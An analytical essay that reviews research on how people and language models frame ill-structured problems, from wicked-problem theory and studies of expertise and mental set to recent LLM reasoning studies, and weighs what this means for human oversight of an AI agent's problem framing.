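The Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* quotes Rittel and Webber's strongest version of this point, that describing a wicked problem in enough detail would require listing every conceivable solution. The commentary argues that this difficulty is treatable. Taken literally, the condition is surely too strong, since a planner can understand poverty better than last year without listing every remedy. It is harder to dismiss the more modest point that the remedy people have in mind affects which facts they look for.

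Rittel and Webber also denied that there is any final test of success. Someone who solves an equation knows when to stop, but planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. The effects of a new motorway last for decades, and people judge them differently depending on where they live and what they value. A city can't build the motorway as an experiment, because removing it wouldn't undo all its effects.

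In both papers, a request leaves out part of the problem, and ideas about the solution change the problem. The papers differ on where the missing parts come from. Simon's architect retrieves them from memory, a handbook, a specialist or the client. For Rittel and Webber, some of the missing parts don't exist yet, because they are choices, and the people affected would choose differently from one another.

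This leads to a disagreement about how to judge success. Simon's architect builds up a list of requirements as they arise and can check the finished plans against it. Rittel and Webber think no such list would settle whether the plans succeed, because the people who have to live with the result can reject its requirements. They would also doubt that planners can divide a problem into parts as neutrally as Simon's architect does. They see every wicked problem as a symptom of another problem, so choosing which part to work on means taking a view of the cause.

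The hospital's problem has gaps of both kinds. An agent can look up when the pharmacy closes, but not whether an extra hour on a trolley for ten patients is worse than a slower start to treatment for one patient with a stroke, unless somebody has already decided. This doesn't refute Simon's argument that a machine can work on such a problem, but his account is little help in establishing that the machine has solved it.

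### What people do with an open problem

In a 1983 study, James Voss and colleagues asked people to imagine they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop production after several years of low productivity. Schunn and Anderson describe the four groups who took part in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (1999): political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other areas, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

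Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was. According to Voss, the specialists on the Soviet Union went over its history, explained why earlier remedies had failed and listed the constraints. They then proposed a few broad solutions, such as more capital investment, which would bring better transport, storage and spare parts for tractors. They defended their proposals at length and answered likely objections. The undergraduates soon began listing separate measures, such as crop rotation, and so did the chemists, who had as much academic training as the specialists.

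These results show how specialists approach an open problem, but not whether their approach works. Nobody tested the proposals on Soviet farms, and the participants got no feedback on them. Schunn and Anderson add that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. The question also included a goal, growing more crops, so it was less open than "solve the drug problem".

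Voss concluded from later work on foreign policy that people usually form one representation of a problem and look for another only if the first doesn't lead to an acceptable solution. Groups can do the same. American officials dealing with the Korean War apparently shared one view and proposed no alternatives, whereas those dealing with the Cuban missile crisis saw it in different ways and proposed different responses. If the same is true of reviewers, a second reader who sees the problem as the first one did is unlikely to think of a better frame.

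In the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students in Chicago about an hour to choose from a collection of objects, arrange them and draw the result. Some students settled on an arrangement quickly. Others spent most of the hour deciding what to draw, and a few were still rearranging things after 50 minutes, according to Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting*. *Problem finding in art*, from the Dutch arts university HKU, reports that five professors rated the unsigned drawings and found those by the students who had explored longest far more creative.

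The researchers traced the students again five years after they graduated. HKU reports that about half had stopped making art, and Boing Boing reports that eight of the 11 students who had explored least had stopped. The accounts differ on whether the researchers found all 31 students or only 27. The explorers were also the more successful artists at a follow-up 18 years after the experiment, according to the education site edCircuit.

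The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* treats this as evidence that exploring the problem led to successful careers, but the study can't show that. It had about 30 students, and they decided for themselves how long to explore, so those who took longer might simply have cared more about art. They also chose their own subject, so the study doesn't separate choosing a problem from framing it, and none of them had a client who could tell them they had drawn the wrong thing. The pattern may not be limited to art, though, since HKU mentions a 1985 study by Moore with similar results for middle-school writers.

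In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud as they worked and could ask for information sheets on topics such as materials, the client's views and a passenger survey. Five design teachers then scored the designs.

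All nine designers interpreted the brief differently, and some changed their interpretation as they worked. After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that was within the assignment. He then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the track. This shocked him, so he made it his goal to change that as well. He started on a container that would suck in and compress litter, and asked to talk to the railway about his interpretation of the brief. Another designer noticed the words "litter system" and expanded the job to include getting the litter off the train, then cut it back. These two got the highest overall scores, 6.6 and 7.0 out of ten, compared with an average of 5.0.

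Dorst and Cross call this process co-evolution, following a model by Mary Lou Maher and colleagues. A designer notices a pattern in the information and uses it to sketch part of a solution. The sketch changes how the designer sees the problem, and the designer then changes the sketch. In different parts of the information sheets, the designers read that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, that cleaners complained about collecting them and that the railway was interested in recycling. All nine put such facts together and decided to keep newspapers separate, which became a key feature of their designs. Each thought the idea was original, although all 21 students in earlier studies had thought of it too.

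Designers work this way outside the laboratory as well. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found regular episodes of co-evolution in a professional team's work. The team leader often started them, and they tended to occur when people expressed uncertainty.

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Schön had already described something similar across the professions. He distinguished problem solving from problem setting, in which practitioners name what they will attend to and frame the context in which they will attend to it. Engineers can use their techniques to build a road, but not to decide which road to build or what to do if it turns out to destroy a neighbourhood. In one of his cases, an architecture student can't fit a school onto an awkward slope. Her teacher suggests imposing a geometry on the site, then draws the result and looks at how it affects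 the rest of the building. He is ready to depart from the geometry later if it doesn't work. On Schön's account, people can't fully judge a frame beforehand because they test it by working with it, and they may change it when the results surprise them.

Simon might not have objected to much of this. The architect he described in 1973 keeps coming across new alternatives. *The Design Process*, an essay on Simon's theory, criticises him for treating design as choosing the best of the available alternatives, which is a poor description of how that architect works. Simon also noted that architects see things in a model that they had missed in their plans.

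### Approving a frame once

The claim about oversight is easiest to act on if framing is a first stage, in which a manager reads the frame, corrects it and approves it, then leaves the agent to work. But the frame she approves may not be the one the agent ends up using. Suppose she chooses to shorten the total stay, and halfway through the agent finds that many patients well enough to leave are waiting for care home places. It could treat the number of places as fixed, or as something the hospital might increase by paying for more. Nobody asked the manager about this at the start because nobody knew it would matter. Fischer warns that AI systems turn provisional frames into infrastructure and hide the breakdowns that used to make people reconsider. That would happen here if the agent assumed the number of places was fixed and built everything else on that assumption.

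Yet organisations routinely approve frames in advance, even for complicated projects. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his assistant laid down the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms, and the Sea Lords then chose among outline schemes. Specialists worked on the engines, magazines and wiring only after that. There is also some evidence that concentrating on the problem early helps. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, reanalysed the sessions of the nine train designers. The three who focused on defining the problem averaged 5.2 overall, compared with 4.6 for the three who focused on generating solutions.

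With three people in each group, those averages mean little. The first group included the designer with the best score but also one of the weakest, and the designer who came second was in the other group. The battleship is a better objection, but the navy approved its frame more than once. After the Sea Lords agreed on a scheme, the departments found that their requirements conflicted and had to meet to work out compromises, which Murray called the most difficult stage. The finished design then went to the Board for approval.

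The navy's example therefore supports approving the broad goal early and returning to it later, especially when requirements conflict. An agent could make this easier by producing full drafts quickly, because a manager can react to a draft rota much as the designers reacted to their sketches. But some oversight of the frame would then happen during execution or when someone looks at a result. Anyone comparing the value of checking the frame with that of checking the work has to allow for this overlap.

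### When people disagree about the frame

A stroke specialist and a ward manager could agree on every figure in the hospital's database and still want different waits shortened. If so, there may be no single correct frame, and skill at framing becomes harder to define. Researchers would have to decide whose aims count before they could score frames for the hospital. A reviewer who rejects an AI system's frame may have found an error, or may just prefer a different one.

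But many disagreements about aims depend partly on facts. The specialist might lose interest in the new rota after learning that ambulances already take stroke patients straight to another unit. Rittel and Webber's explanations of poverty are competing accounts of its causes, and evidence can at least rule some of them out. Some frames are also wrong by almost anyone's values. Neither the people who wrote the rules for cockpit doors nor the airlines and passengers wanted to help a co-pilot lock out his captain.

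Still, facts can narrow the choice of frames without reducing it to one. Suppose everyone accepts that the new rota would save two stroke patients a year, and that the work on the wards would spare thousands of people several hours on a trolley. If the hospital can afford only one, it can't choose between them by collecting more data on waiting times. Voss similarly argues that experts can disagree on American trade policy towards China because they hold different convictions or give different weight to the same constraints.

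A reviewer can use evidence to show that a frame rests on a false belief or leaves out something everyone concerned would have wanted. Reviewers can also point out when an agent has taken a side in a dispute the hospital hasn't settled, but they may have no authority to settle the dispute themselves.

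## How experts frame problems and when expertise misleads them

A reviewer's ability to judge a frame depends partly on what the reviewer knows. Research on expertise shows that experts and beginners see different things in the same problem, which helps explain why Voss's specialists on the Soviet Union spent longer than the chemists working out the problem. It has also found cases where people who knew more did worse.

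### Sorting physics problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight experts and eight novices to group 24 textbook mechanics problems, typed on cards, by how they would solve them. The experts were advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Neither group could use pencil and paper.

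Both groups averaged between eight and nine piles, but they sorted the problems differently. All eight undergraduates grouped a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disk, and several had a pile for blocks on inclined planes or for springs. The doctoral students sorted by physical law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, so problems that looked nothing alike ended up in the same pile. They also took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30.

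A later experiment shows why the difference matters. Two physicists and two students who had earned an A in mechanics read problems and described how they would approach them. In one problem, a block falls onto a spring. One of the physicists decided it was about energy, and set the block's energy at the top equal to the energy stored in the spring at the bottom. One of the students remembered a formula for gravity and a formula for springs, noticed that both contained a force, and set the two forces equal. That equation gives the point where the forces balance, but the block is moving fastest there and keeps compressing the spring, so the student's method can't give the maximum compression.

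When Chi and colleagues asked eight physics graduate students and eight beginners to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, the two groups chose largely the same words. But the graduate students drew conclusions from those words, for example that a problem had a "before and after" or that no outside forces were acting. The beginners mostly mentioned things the problem named, such as friction. Both groups had the same facts for framing the problem, but the graduate students knew which ones mattered and why.

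The finding is less secure than its fame suggests. *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer) reports that attempts to replicate it often fail because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (Mason and Singh) also reports results that contrast with the original ones. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that surface features affect experts too. They relied mainly on the underlying physics to judge whether two problems had similar solutions, but did worse when the problems looked alike.

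Textbook problems also have goals that are already set, so sorting them tests whether people can find a good representation, but not whether they would notice that someone had asked the wrong question.

### How doctors condense a case

Doctors do something similar when they reduce a patient's story to a sentence or two, which medical teachers call a problem representation. In an invented case, a 55-year-old man says his knee swelled overnight, he can't bear a sheet touching it, and his big toe did the same thing last spring. His doctor might summarise this as "sudden, recurrent, severe inflammation of a single joint in a middle-aged man". Put that way, the case resembles gout, but it also resembles an infected joint, which the doctor has to rule out.

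Georges Bordage, a researcher in medical education, and his colleagues found in the 1990s that students and doctors who put cases into abstract terms of this kind (sudden or gradual, one joint or several) tended to diagnose them more accurately. But the diagnosis may come first, since a doctor who has already thought of gout knows which details to keep in the summary. In 2002, Mathieu Nendaz and Bordage tested whether the terms help by prompting medical students to use them when summarising cases. The students used more of the terms, but their diagnoses didn't become more accurate. A good summary therefore seems to depend on knowing the diseases, which the right vocabulary can't replace.

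Condensing a case also loses information. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reviews studies in which doctors diagnosed more accurately than trainees but remembered less of the exact information in the case. The loss is usually worth it, but a colleague who hears only "recurrent inflammation of a single joint" can't tell that the patient also mentioned a recent cut on his leg. Similarly, a manager who approves an agent's one-paragraph statement of a problem can't tell from it which details the agent left out.

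### Recognising a situation and doubting it

The commander of a fire crew may have less than a minute to decide what to do. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied such decisions in the 1980s. The commanders usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the situation as a familiar kind, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

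Experts often can't explain what they have recognised. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that some babies had dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers took the nurses through particular cases in detail and identified the signs the nurses were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the findings to develop training for new nurses.

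A commander who considers one option at a time relies heavily on having recognised the situation correctly. Klein's data-frame theory, which he introduced with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, describes how people come to doubt that recognition. In this theory, a "frame" is an explanation of what is going on, so it is narrower than a problem frame. *Data-Frame Theory*, a page on Klein's website, describes people as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. They use the frame to decide what to look for next. When something doesn't fit, they can explain it away, add to the frame, or look for another one.

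One of Klein's best-known stories shows this. A lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. Because he had learned what a kitchen fire should be like, he could notice that this fire was different.

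People remember this story because the floor collapsed, and they rarely hear about crews who withdrew from floors that held. Still, it suggests how knowledge can help someone recognise a bad frame. According to *How Experts Sensemake*, a discussion on the Commoncog forum, experts and novices build, question and replace frames in the same ways. If so, the expert's advantage is more accurate expectations, because people are surprised only when events differ from what they expected.

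### Water jars and chess

Expectations can also keep people from seeing an alternative. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using three jars. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once, and then fill the 3-unit jar from it twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

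After several problems that could be solved the same way, people were given one with jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The familiar method works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but it is much easier to fill the 15-unit and 3-unit jars and add them together. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while almost everyone who hadn't practised found the short one.

Luchins then gave people a problem that the familiar method couldn't solve. The jars held 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target was 25. The familiar method gives 42, but filling the 28-unit jar and pouring off 3 leaves 25. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) note in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that many people declared such a problem insoluble, although people who hadn't practised the method solved it quickly. When Luchins led schoolchildren to believe that their speed would affect their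 grades, only three out of 98 solved it, compared with about four in ten without that pressure.

Mental set affects strong chess players within their own field, just as it affects people who have used a method for only ten minutes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, asked expert players to find the shortest win in a position that had two. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar three-move win. The players soon saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. An eye tracker showed that they kept looking mostly at the squares involved in the smothered mate, and none found the shorter win.

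Another group saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible. All of them found the three-move win. Bilalić and colleagues had run a similar comparison with players at six levels of skill:

| Level of player | Found the shorter win when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
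| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

When the position included a familiar win, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. Those levels are three standard deviations apart, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never beat the stronger one.

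The strongest players, the International Masters, resisted the familiar solution best. Half of them escaped it, while none of the Candidate Masters did, so these figures do not show that expertise makes people rigid. It is more worrying that the players sincerely but wrongly believed that they were searching widely. A manager who says that she considered other ways to frame the hospital's problem may also sincerely believe it and be wrong.

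### When knowing more makes people do worse

Wiley tested whether knowledge of a subject can act as a mental set even without practice problems to induce one. She used puzzles in which people see three words, one at a time, and find a fourth that forms a phrase with each. The answer is "home" for "plate", "broken" and "rest", but "glass" for "plate", "broken" and "shot". A baseball fan is likely to think of home plate first in both puzzles, and "home" seems right until the third word appears.

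*Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997), an early report of this work, describes an experiment with 24 students, split in half by their scores on a baseball quiz. Both halves solved 50% of the puzzles unrelated to baseball. On the misleading puzzles, the students who knew less about baseball solved 40%, and those who knew more solved 15%.

Like insight problems, Wiley's misleading puzzles can't show how often the obvious approach fails in real work. Her fans were also undergraduates with a decent quiz score, so they were experts only in a loose sense. She also reviews studies that are closer to professional life. Experienced accountants were less likely than novices to apply a new tax rule that disallowed certain standard deductions, even though they had just read about it. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices with a version of the game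 that changed the bidding. In both cases, a rule that the experts had long treated as fixed had changed.

It is also hard to talk people out of a set that comes from their own knowledge. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them switched to the short method. But *When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that warning baseball fans not to use their knowledge of baseball didn't help. Taking a break helped only people who knew little about the game. The fans improved when they got hints about the answer during the break, which suggests that they needed outside help to do what Ohlsson calls relaxing a constraint.

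### Stopping too early in diagnosis

Doctors call a related failure premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. The patient with the swollen knee might get tablets for gout when he has an infection, because gout explained nearly everything and the doctor never asked about the cut on his leg.

In a 2005 study, Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon examined 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine. Faulty thinking contributed to 74 of them and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65, with many cases involving both. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering reasonable alternatives. Lack of knowledge was rare, so most of these doctors probably knew about the disease they missed.

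The investigators knew how each case had turned out, which makes it easy to see where a doctor should have kept looking. Doctors stop considering alternatives in every case they finish, usually with good reason, but the investigators studied only errors. Their hundred cases therefore can't show how often doctors are right to stop at the same point. The study does show that a doctor can have the relevant knowledge and still not use it.

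Similarly, Bilalić and colleagues point to research in which expert X-ray readers tended to miss further abnormalities once they had found one. A reviewer who finds and corrects one fault in an agent's frame might likewise feel the job is done.

### When expert judgement is reliable

Klein had spent years documenting the skill of firefighters and nurses before he began working with Kahneman, who had spent years documenting professional overconfidence. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate.

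To their surprise, they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The situation must contain stable patterns that link signs the expert can observe to particular outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience builds expertise only if it provides immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task. Judgments about burning buildings and sick babies largely meet these conditions, but share price and long-range political forecasts don't.

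Professionals can meet the conditions for expertise in one part of their work and not in another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An expert's judgment is therefore reliable only when a new case resembles the ones they learned from, and they may not notice when it doesn't. Their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because people feel sure when the information they have is consistent, even if there is little of it.

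Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for sensing which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Where patterns are weak, simple formulas often predict better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas predicted better in 63 and clinicians in only eight. Before anyone can use such a formula, somebody has to choose what to predict, how to measure it and which facts might bear on it. Those choices make up much of the frame, and people made them before the comparisons began, so the results don't show that machines frame problems better.

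### Whether the supervisor of an AI system meets these conditions

The hospital manager meets some of the conditions. She has probably run departments for years, and much of her work gives quick feedback. If she approves a rota the nurses can't work, she will know by the end of the week. If an agent assumes ward rounds can start at 6 a.m., she is likely to see the mistake at once.

She gets much poorer feedback on whether she chose the right problem. She may set the purpose of a major project only a few times a year, and the results take months and depend on many other things. She also never learns what would have happened if she had framed the problem differently. If she judges the new rota by the first wait, the improvement will seem to confirm that she was right. Like the doctor with the unwashed hands, she would then be misled by her own results, though she would have failed to help the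 patients on trolleys rather than harmed them.

A supervisor can learn what kinds of mistakes a particular AI model makes, but developers replace their models often, and the next one may make different mistakes. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. People may also lose expertise they no longer use.

A software engineer who gives an agent ten small jobs a day and hears from users the next morning could learn fairly quickly which of the agent's interpretations go wrong. So the claim that people can recognise a bad frame with reasonable effort is most plausible for small, frequent tasks with quick results. It is harder to defend for large, rare decisions, where a framing error is likely to do the most harm.

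### A second expert or an outsider

If people can't see past their own knowledge, someone else might help. Wiley and Jolly gave ten misleading baseball puzzles to pairs of students. In some pairs both students knew a lot about baseball, in some neither did, and in the rest only one did. The mixed pairs solved about eight puzzles on average, and the other two kinds solved about six.

Each partner in the mixed pairs contributed about half of the correct solutions, so the outsider didn't simply supply the answers. Wiley and Jolly suggest that saying "home" aloud, or hearing it, helped the fans realise that it didn't work and move on. If so, a second fan should help too, and the pairs of fans did seem to do somewhat better than earlier studies of fans working alone would predict.

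The experiment had only seven pairs of each kind, however, and the difference between the mixed pairs and the pairs of fans was not statistically significant. The pairs also had more time for each puzzle than the people who had worked alone, which makes comparisons between pairs and individuals unreliable. The experiment gives a reason to try an outsider but can't establish that an outsider is better than a second expert.

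Word puzzles also make it easy for an outsider to contribute, because everyone knows the word "glass" and can see that it fits. A visitor who knows nothing about hospitals might ask a useful question about waiting times but couldn't judge the answer. The better choice is probably someone who knows a different part of the same problem. Two emergency doctors may both look first at how patients arrive, while a ward nurse knows why the beds upstairs are still full.

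## How language models represent and restate problems

One premise of the argument about oversight is that people frame problems better than AI systems do. The experiments on physicists, chess players and baseball fans can't test this premise, because they compare people only with other people. The most direct test would be to give people and AI systems the same vague request and compare the outcomes their frames led to. Researchers have mostly tested how well a system represents a problem after somebody else has set the goal. These narrower tests still bear on the premise, because working out which facts matter is part of framing.

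### People and models on the same 30 problems

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models reason. They collected about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models. To compare the two directly, they wrote 30 problems that need no expert knowledge. Ten are story problems, in which a short narrative contains a calculation. Ten are diagnosis problems, which ask what has gone wrong and what to do about it. The other ten are case analyses, in which several people want different things and the goal is unclear.

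Li and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. This produced 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen of the models each produced one trace per problem, for a total of 450.

In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person and active on social media. One participant and a small model, Olmo-3-7B, both concluded that the two friends had different styles of communicating. The participant reached this conclusion by talking about feelings, explaining that prompt replies were reassuring. The model broke the situation into parts and discussed it from an outsider's perspective, using more than twice as many words in its trace.

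To compare traces like these, Li and colleagues listed 28 elements of reasoning drawn from psychology research. These include selective attention (picking out the relevant details), forward chaining (working step by step from known facts towards the goal) and verification (checking a step). Another model, GPT-4.1, marked where each element occurred and scored it 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for length because longer traces contain more of almost every element.

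Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, but often in a different order. In the wider collection, forward chaining was the most common first element both in the models' diagnosis traces (45%) and in their traces for problems with a fixed procedure, such as solving an equation (36%). The sequences most closely associated with correct answers began with selective attention. Li and colleagues conclude that models most often start building a solution before they have represented the problem. They contrast this with the physics experts who looked for underlying principles first.

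The pattern has exceptions. More than half of the diagnosis traces began with some other element. On the ten case analyses, the typical model trace and the typical human transcript both included selective attention near the start. On the ten story problems, successful sequences from both models and humans began with forward chaining, presumably because there is little to represent in a short calculation.

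Less structure in the problems also affected people's and models' scores differently. The table shows how the average scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, changed between the story problems and the case analyses.

| Element | Change for people | Change for models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking individual steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Judging overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Setting and adjusting goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
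| Assessing one's own knowledge and ability | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Models checked their work much less on the case analyses, whereas people checked almost as much as before. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check themselves in training that rewards verifiable answers, so they do it less when nothing can be recomputed. But the models had more room to decline, since their traces averaged 0.67 for verification across all 30 problems, compared with 0.41 for people.

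Failed reasoning was easier to spot in people than in models. People's transcripts averaged 1.81 for logical coherence when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong, and some participants remarked that they weren't good at this type of problem. The models' traces averaged 1.94 for right answers and about 1.77 for wrong ones. A coherent trace therefore gives a supervisor little evidence that the reasoning worked.

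### Who gave the better answers

These habits make the models look like the weaker solvers, but they did better. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, and it rated 507 of 1,343 human answers as correct, or 38%. The published averages imply a figure of about 80% for the models. Verification, for example, averaged 0.79 in their correct traces, 0.21 in their incorrect ones and 0.67 overall. If *p* is the share of correct traces, then

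0.79*p* + 0.21(1 − *p*) = 0.67

which gives *p* ≈ 0.79. The averages for other elements lead to nearly the same result.

This gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability. For problems without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 counted a response as correct if it was at least as good as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, another language model. A transcript of someone thinking aloud would be at a disadvantage in that comparison even if the person's diagnosis was sound. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the problems. Specialists like those Voss studied, working on problems in their own field, might have done much better.

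The 15 models, all open-weight (anyone can download them), weren't the best available at the time either. A comparison between real specialists and the best current models could favor either group.

For ordinary people and everyday problems, though, the study counts against the premise. The participants said more than the models did about the context and about what they knew, and they checked themselves more steadily as problems became vaguer, but their answers were no better overall. Answers also depend on how well a problem is solved once it has been represented. People may have been better at representing the problems and worse at solving them, but the study can't separate the effects of these two steps.

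### Telling a model to represent the problem first

If models skip a useful step, telling them to take it should help. For each type of problem, Li and colleagues took the sequence of elements most closely associated with success, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions, and put these before the problem. For a dilemma, the model first has to identify the central conflict, the options, the people affected and the hard limits. It then has to come up with several ways to resolve the conflict and check that its conclusions are consistent.

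Among the five most capable models in this experiment, accuracy on ill-structured problems rose by 9.7 percentage points. It rose by 18.8 points on dilemmas and 8.4 on case analyses. On design problems, which are probably closest to the hospital's request, it rose by 2.0 points with a standard error of 2.6, so there may have been no real gain. The five least capable models lost 3.6 points on average across all types of problem. Li and colleagues think these models struggled to follow a long plan while solving a problem.

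The gain suggests that the stronger models could do better than they usually did, but not that representing the problem first was the reason. Li and colleagues didn't test that step by itself, and the instructions for each type of problem covered seven elements. The instructions for dilemmas ran to more than 1,200 words.

The scoring may also be biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions, as well as the reference answers for problems that had no checkable answer. The instructions may have raised scores on these problems by making the models' responses more like Claude's. This would matter most for dilemmas, where the gain was largest.

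If the gain is real, it weakens the case for having a person check the framing of every problem, because a fixed text produced the gain without anyone having to look at the individual problems.

### Restating a problem without changing it

The wording of a problem can also help or hinder the solver. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, measured how much this matters for language models by rewriting problems in mathematics, logic and programming. To leave the task unchanged, each rewrite had to keep every fact, quantity, relation and assumption the solver needs, impose the same constraints, ask for the same thing, and have the same correct answers. The model that produced the rewrite never saw the answer and was not allowed to include intermediate results that would solve part of the problem.

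Replacing the goal of a faster lift with a less frustrating wait is not a legal rewrite under this definition, because it changes what is wanted. A legal rewrite of the hospital's request would have to leave "waiting" as ambiguous as before. So the study is about how a problem is represented when the goal stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of rewrite. Decomposition spells out the subgoals. Typed reformulation recasts the problem as a different kind of task, such as planning or verification. Concept reduction removes the story and states the underlying relations at one of three levels of abstraction.

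One programming problem was originally worded as an instruction to add a tuple, which is a fixed group of values, to a list. GPT-4o-mini altered the existing list and failed the test. After a typed reformulation turned the instruction into a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. The same kind of rewrite led to an error on a question about how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. GPT-4o-mini answered the original question correctly, but the rewrite turned it into something like a policy evaluation, and the model missed the important clue and answered incorrectly.

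Zhang and colleagues audited the rewrites in three stages. A program looked for errors such as missing numbers and changed units, GPT-4o compared each rewrite with the original, and people checked samples. Two people then independently judged 240 rewrites that had passed. They agreed on 95% of them and disagreed about whether the other 12 were illegal. A few rewrites may therefore have helped by changing the problem rather than making it clearer.

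Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,064 problems. On average, the models solved 56.0% of the problems in the original wording. The average rose to 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if a model got it right in any of the available wordings.

That figure overstates the benefit, because it relies on knowing afterwards which wording worked. Each problem could have six versions or more: the original, one decomposition, three levels of concept reduction and at least one typed reformulation. Suppose a model guesses at random on a question with four options. With one version, it has a 25% chance of being right. With six, the chance that at least one guess is right is

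1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82

The rewrites would appear to have more than tripled the model's accuracy, although they had done nothing.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this with GPT-4o-mini, which solved 43.7% of the problems in the original wording. Six tries at the original wording raised the figure to 54.8%. The original plus five loose paraphrases gave 60.3%, and the original plus a fixed set of the structured rewrites gave 76.0%. Extra attempts explain some of the gain but apparently not all of it. I am cautious about the remainder too, because structured rewrites may make a model's answers more varied than paraphrases do, and the scoring favors varied answers.

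A stricter test is picking the right rewrite in advance. In two conditions, GPT-4o decided whether and how to rewrite each of 1,064 new problems. In the first, it had only the problem. In the second, it also had a table of which rewrites had helped which types of problem in the first set, and a filter discarded rewrites that looked faulty. In a third condition, rewrites were chosen at random and put through the same filter.

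| How the rewrite was chosen | Problems rewritten | Change in accuracy on those problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o unaided | 208 | −5.6 points |
| At random, with the filter | 193 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o with the table and the filter | 199 | +11.0 points |

With the table, accuracy on the whole set rose only from 61.7% to 63.8%, because more than four-fifths of the problems kept their original wording. The gain on the rewritten problems was 31.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B but 2.0 for GPT-5-mini, so better wording may matter less for stronger models.

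Most of the harm from unaided rewriting came on problems that a model had already solved in the original wording. On these, GPT-4o's unaided choices led to a wrong answer 13.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it had the table. In the first set of problems, typed reformulation lowered accuracy by about 24 points on those that involved searching or classifying, while decomposition raised it by 8.7 and 16.7 points.

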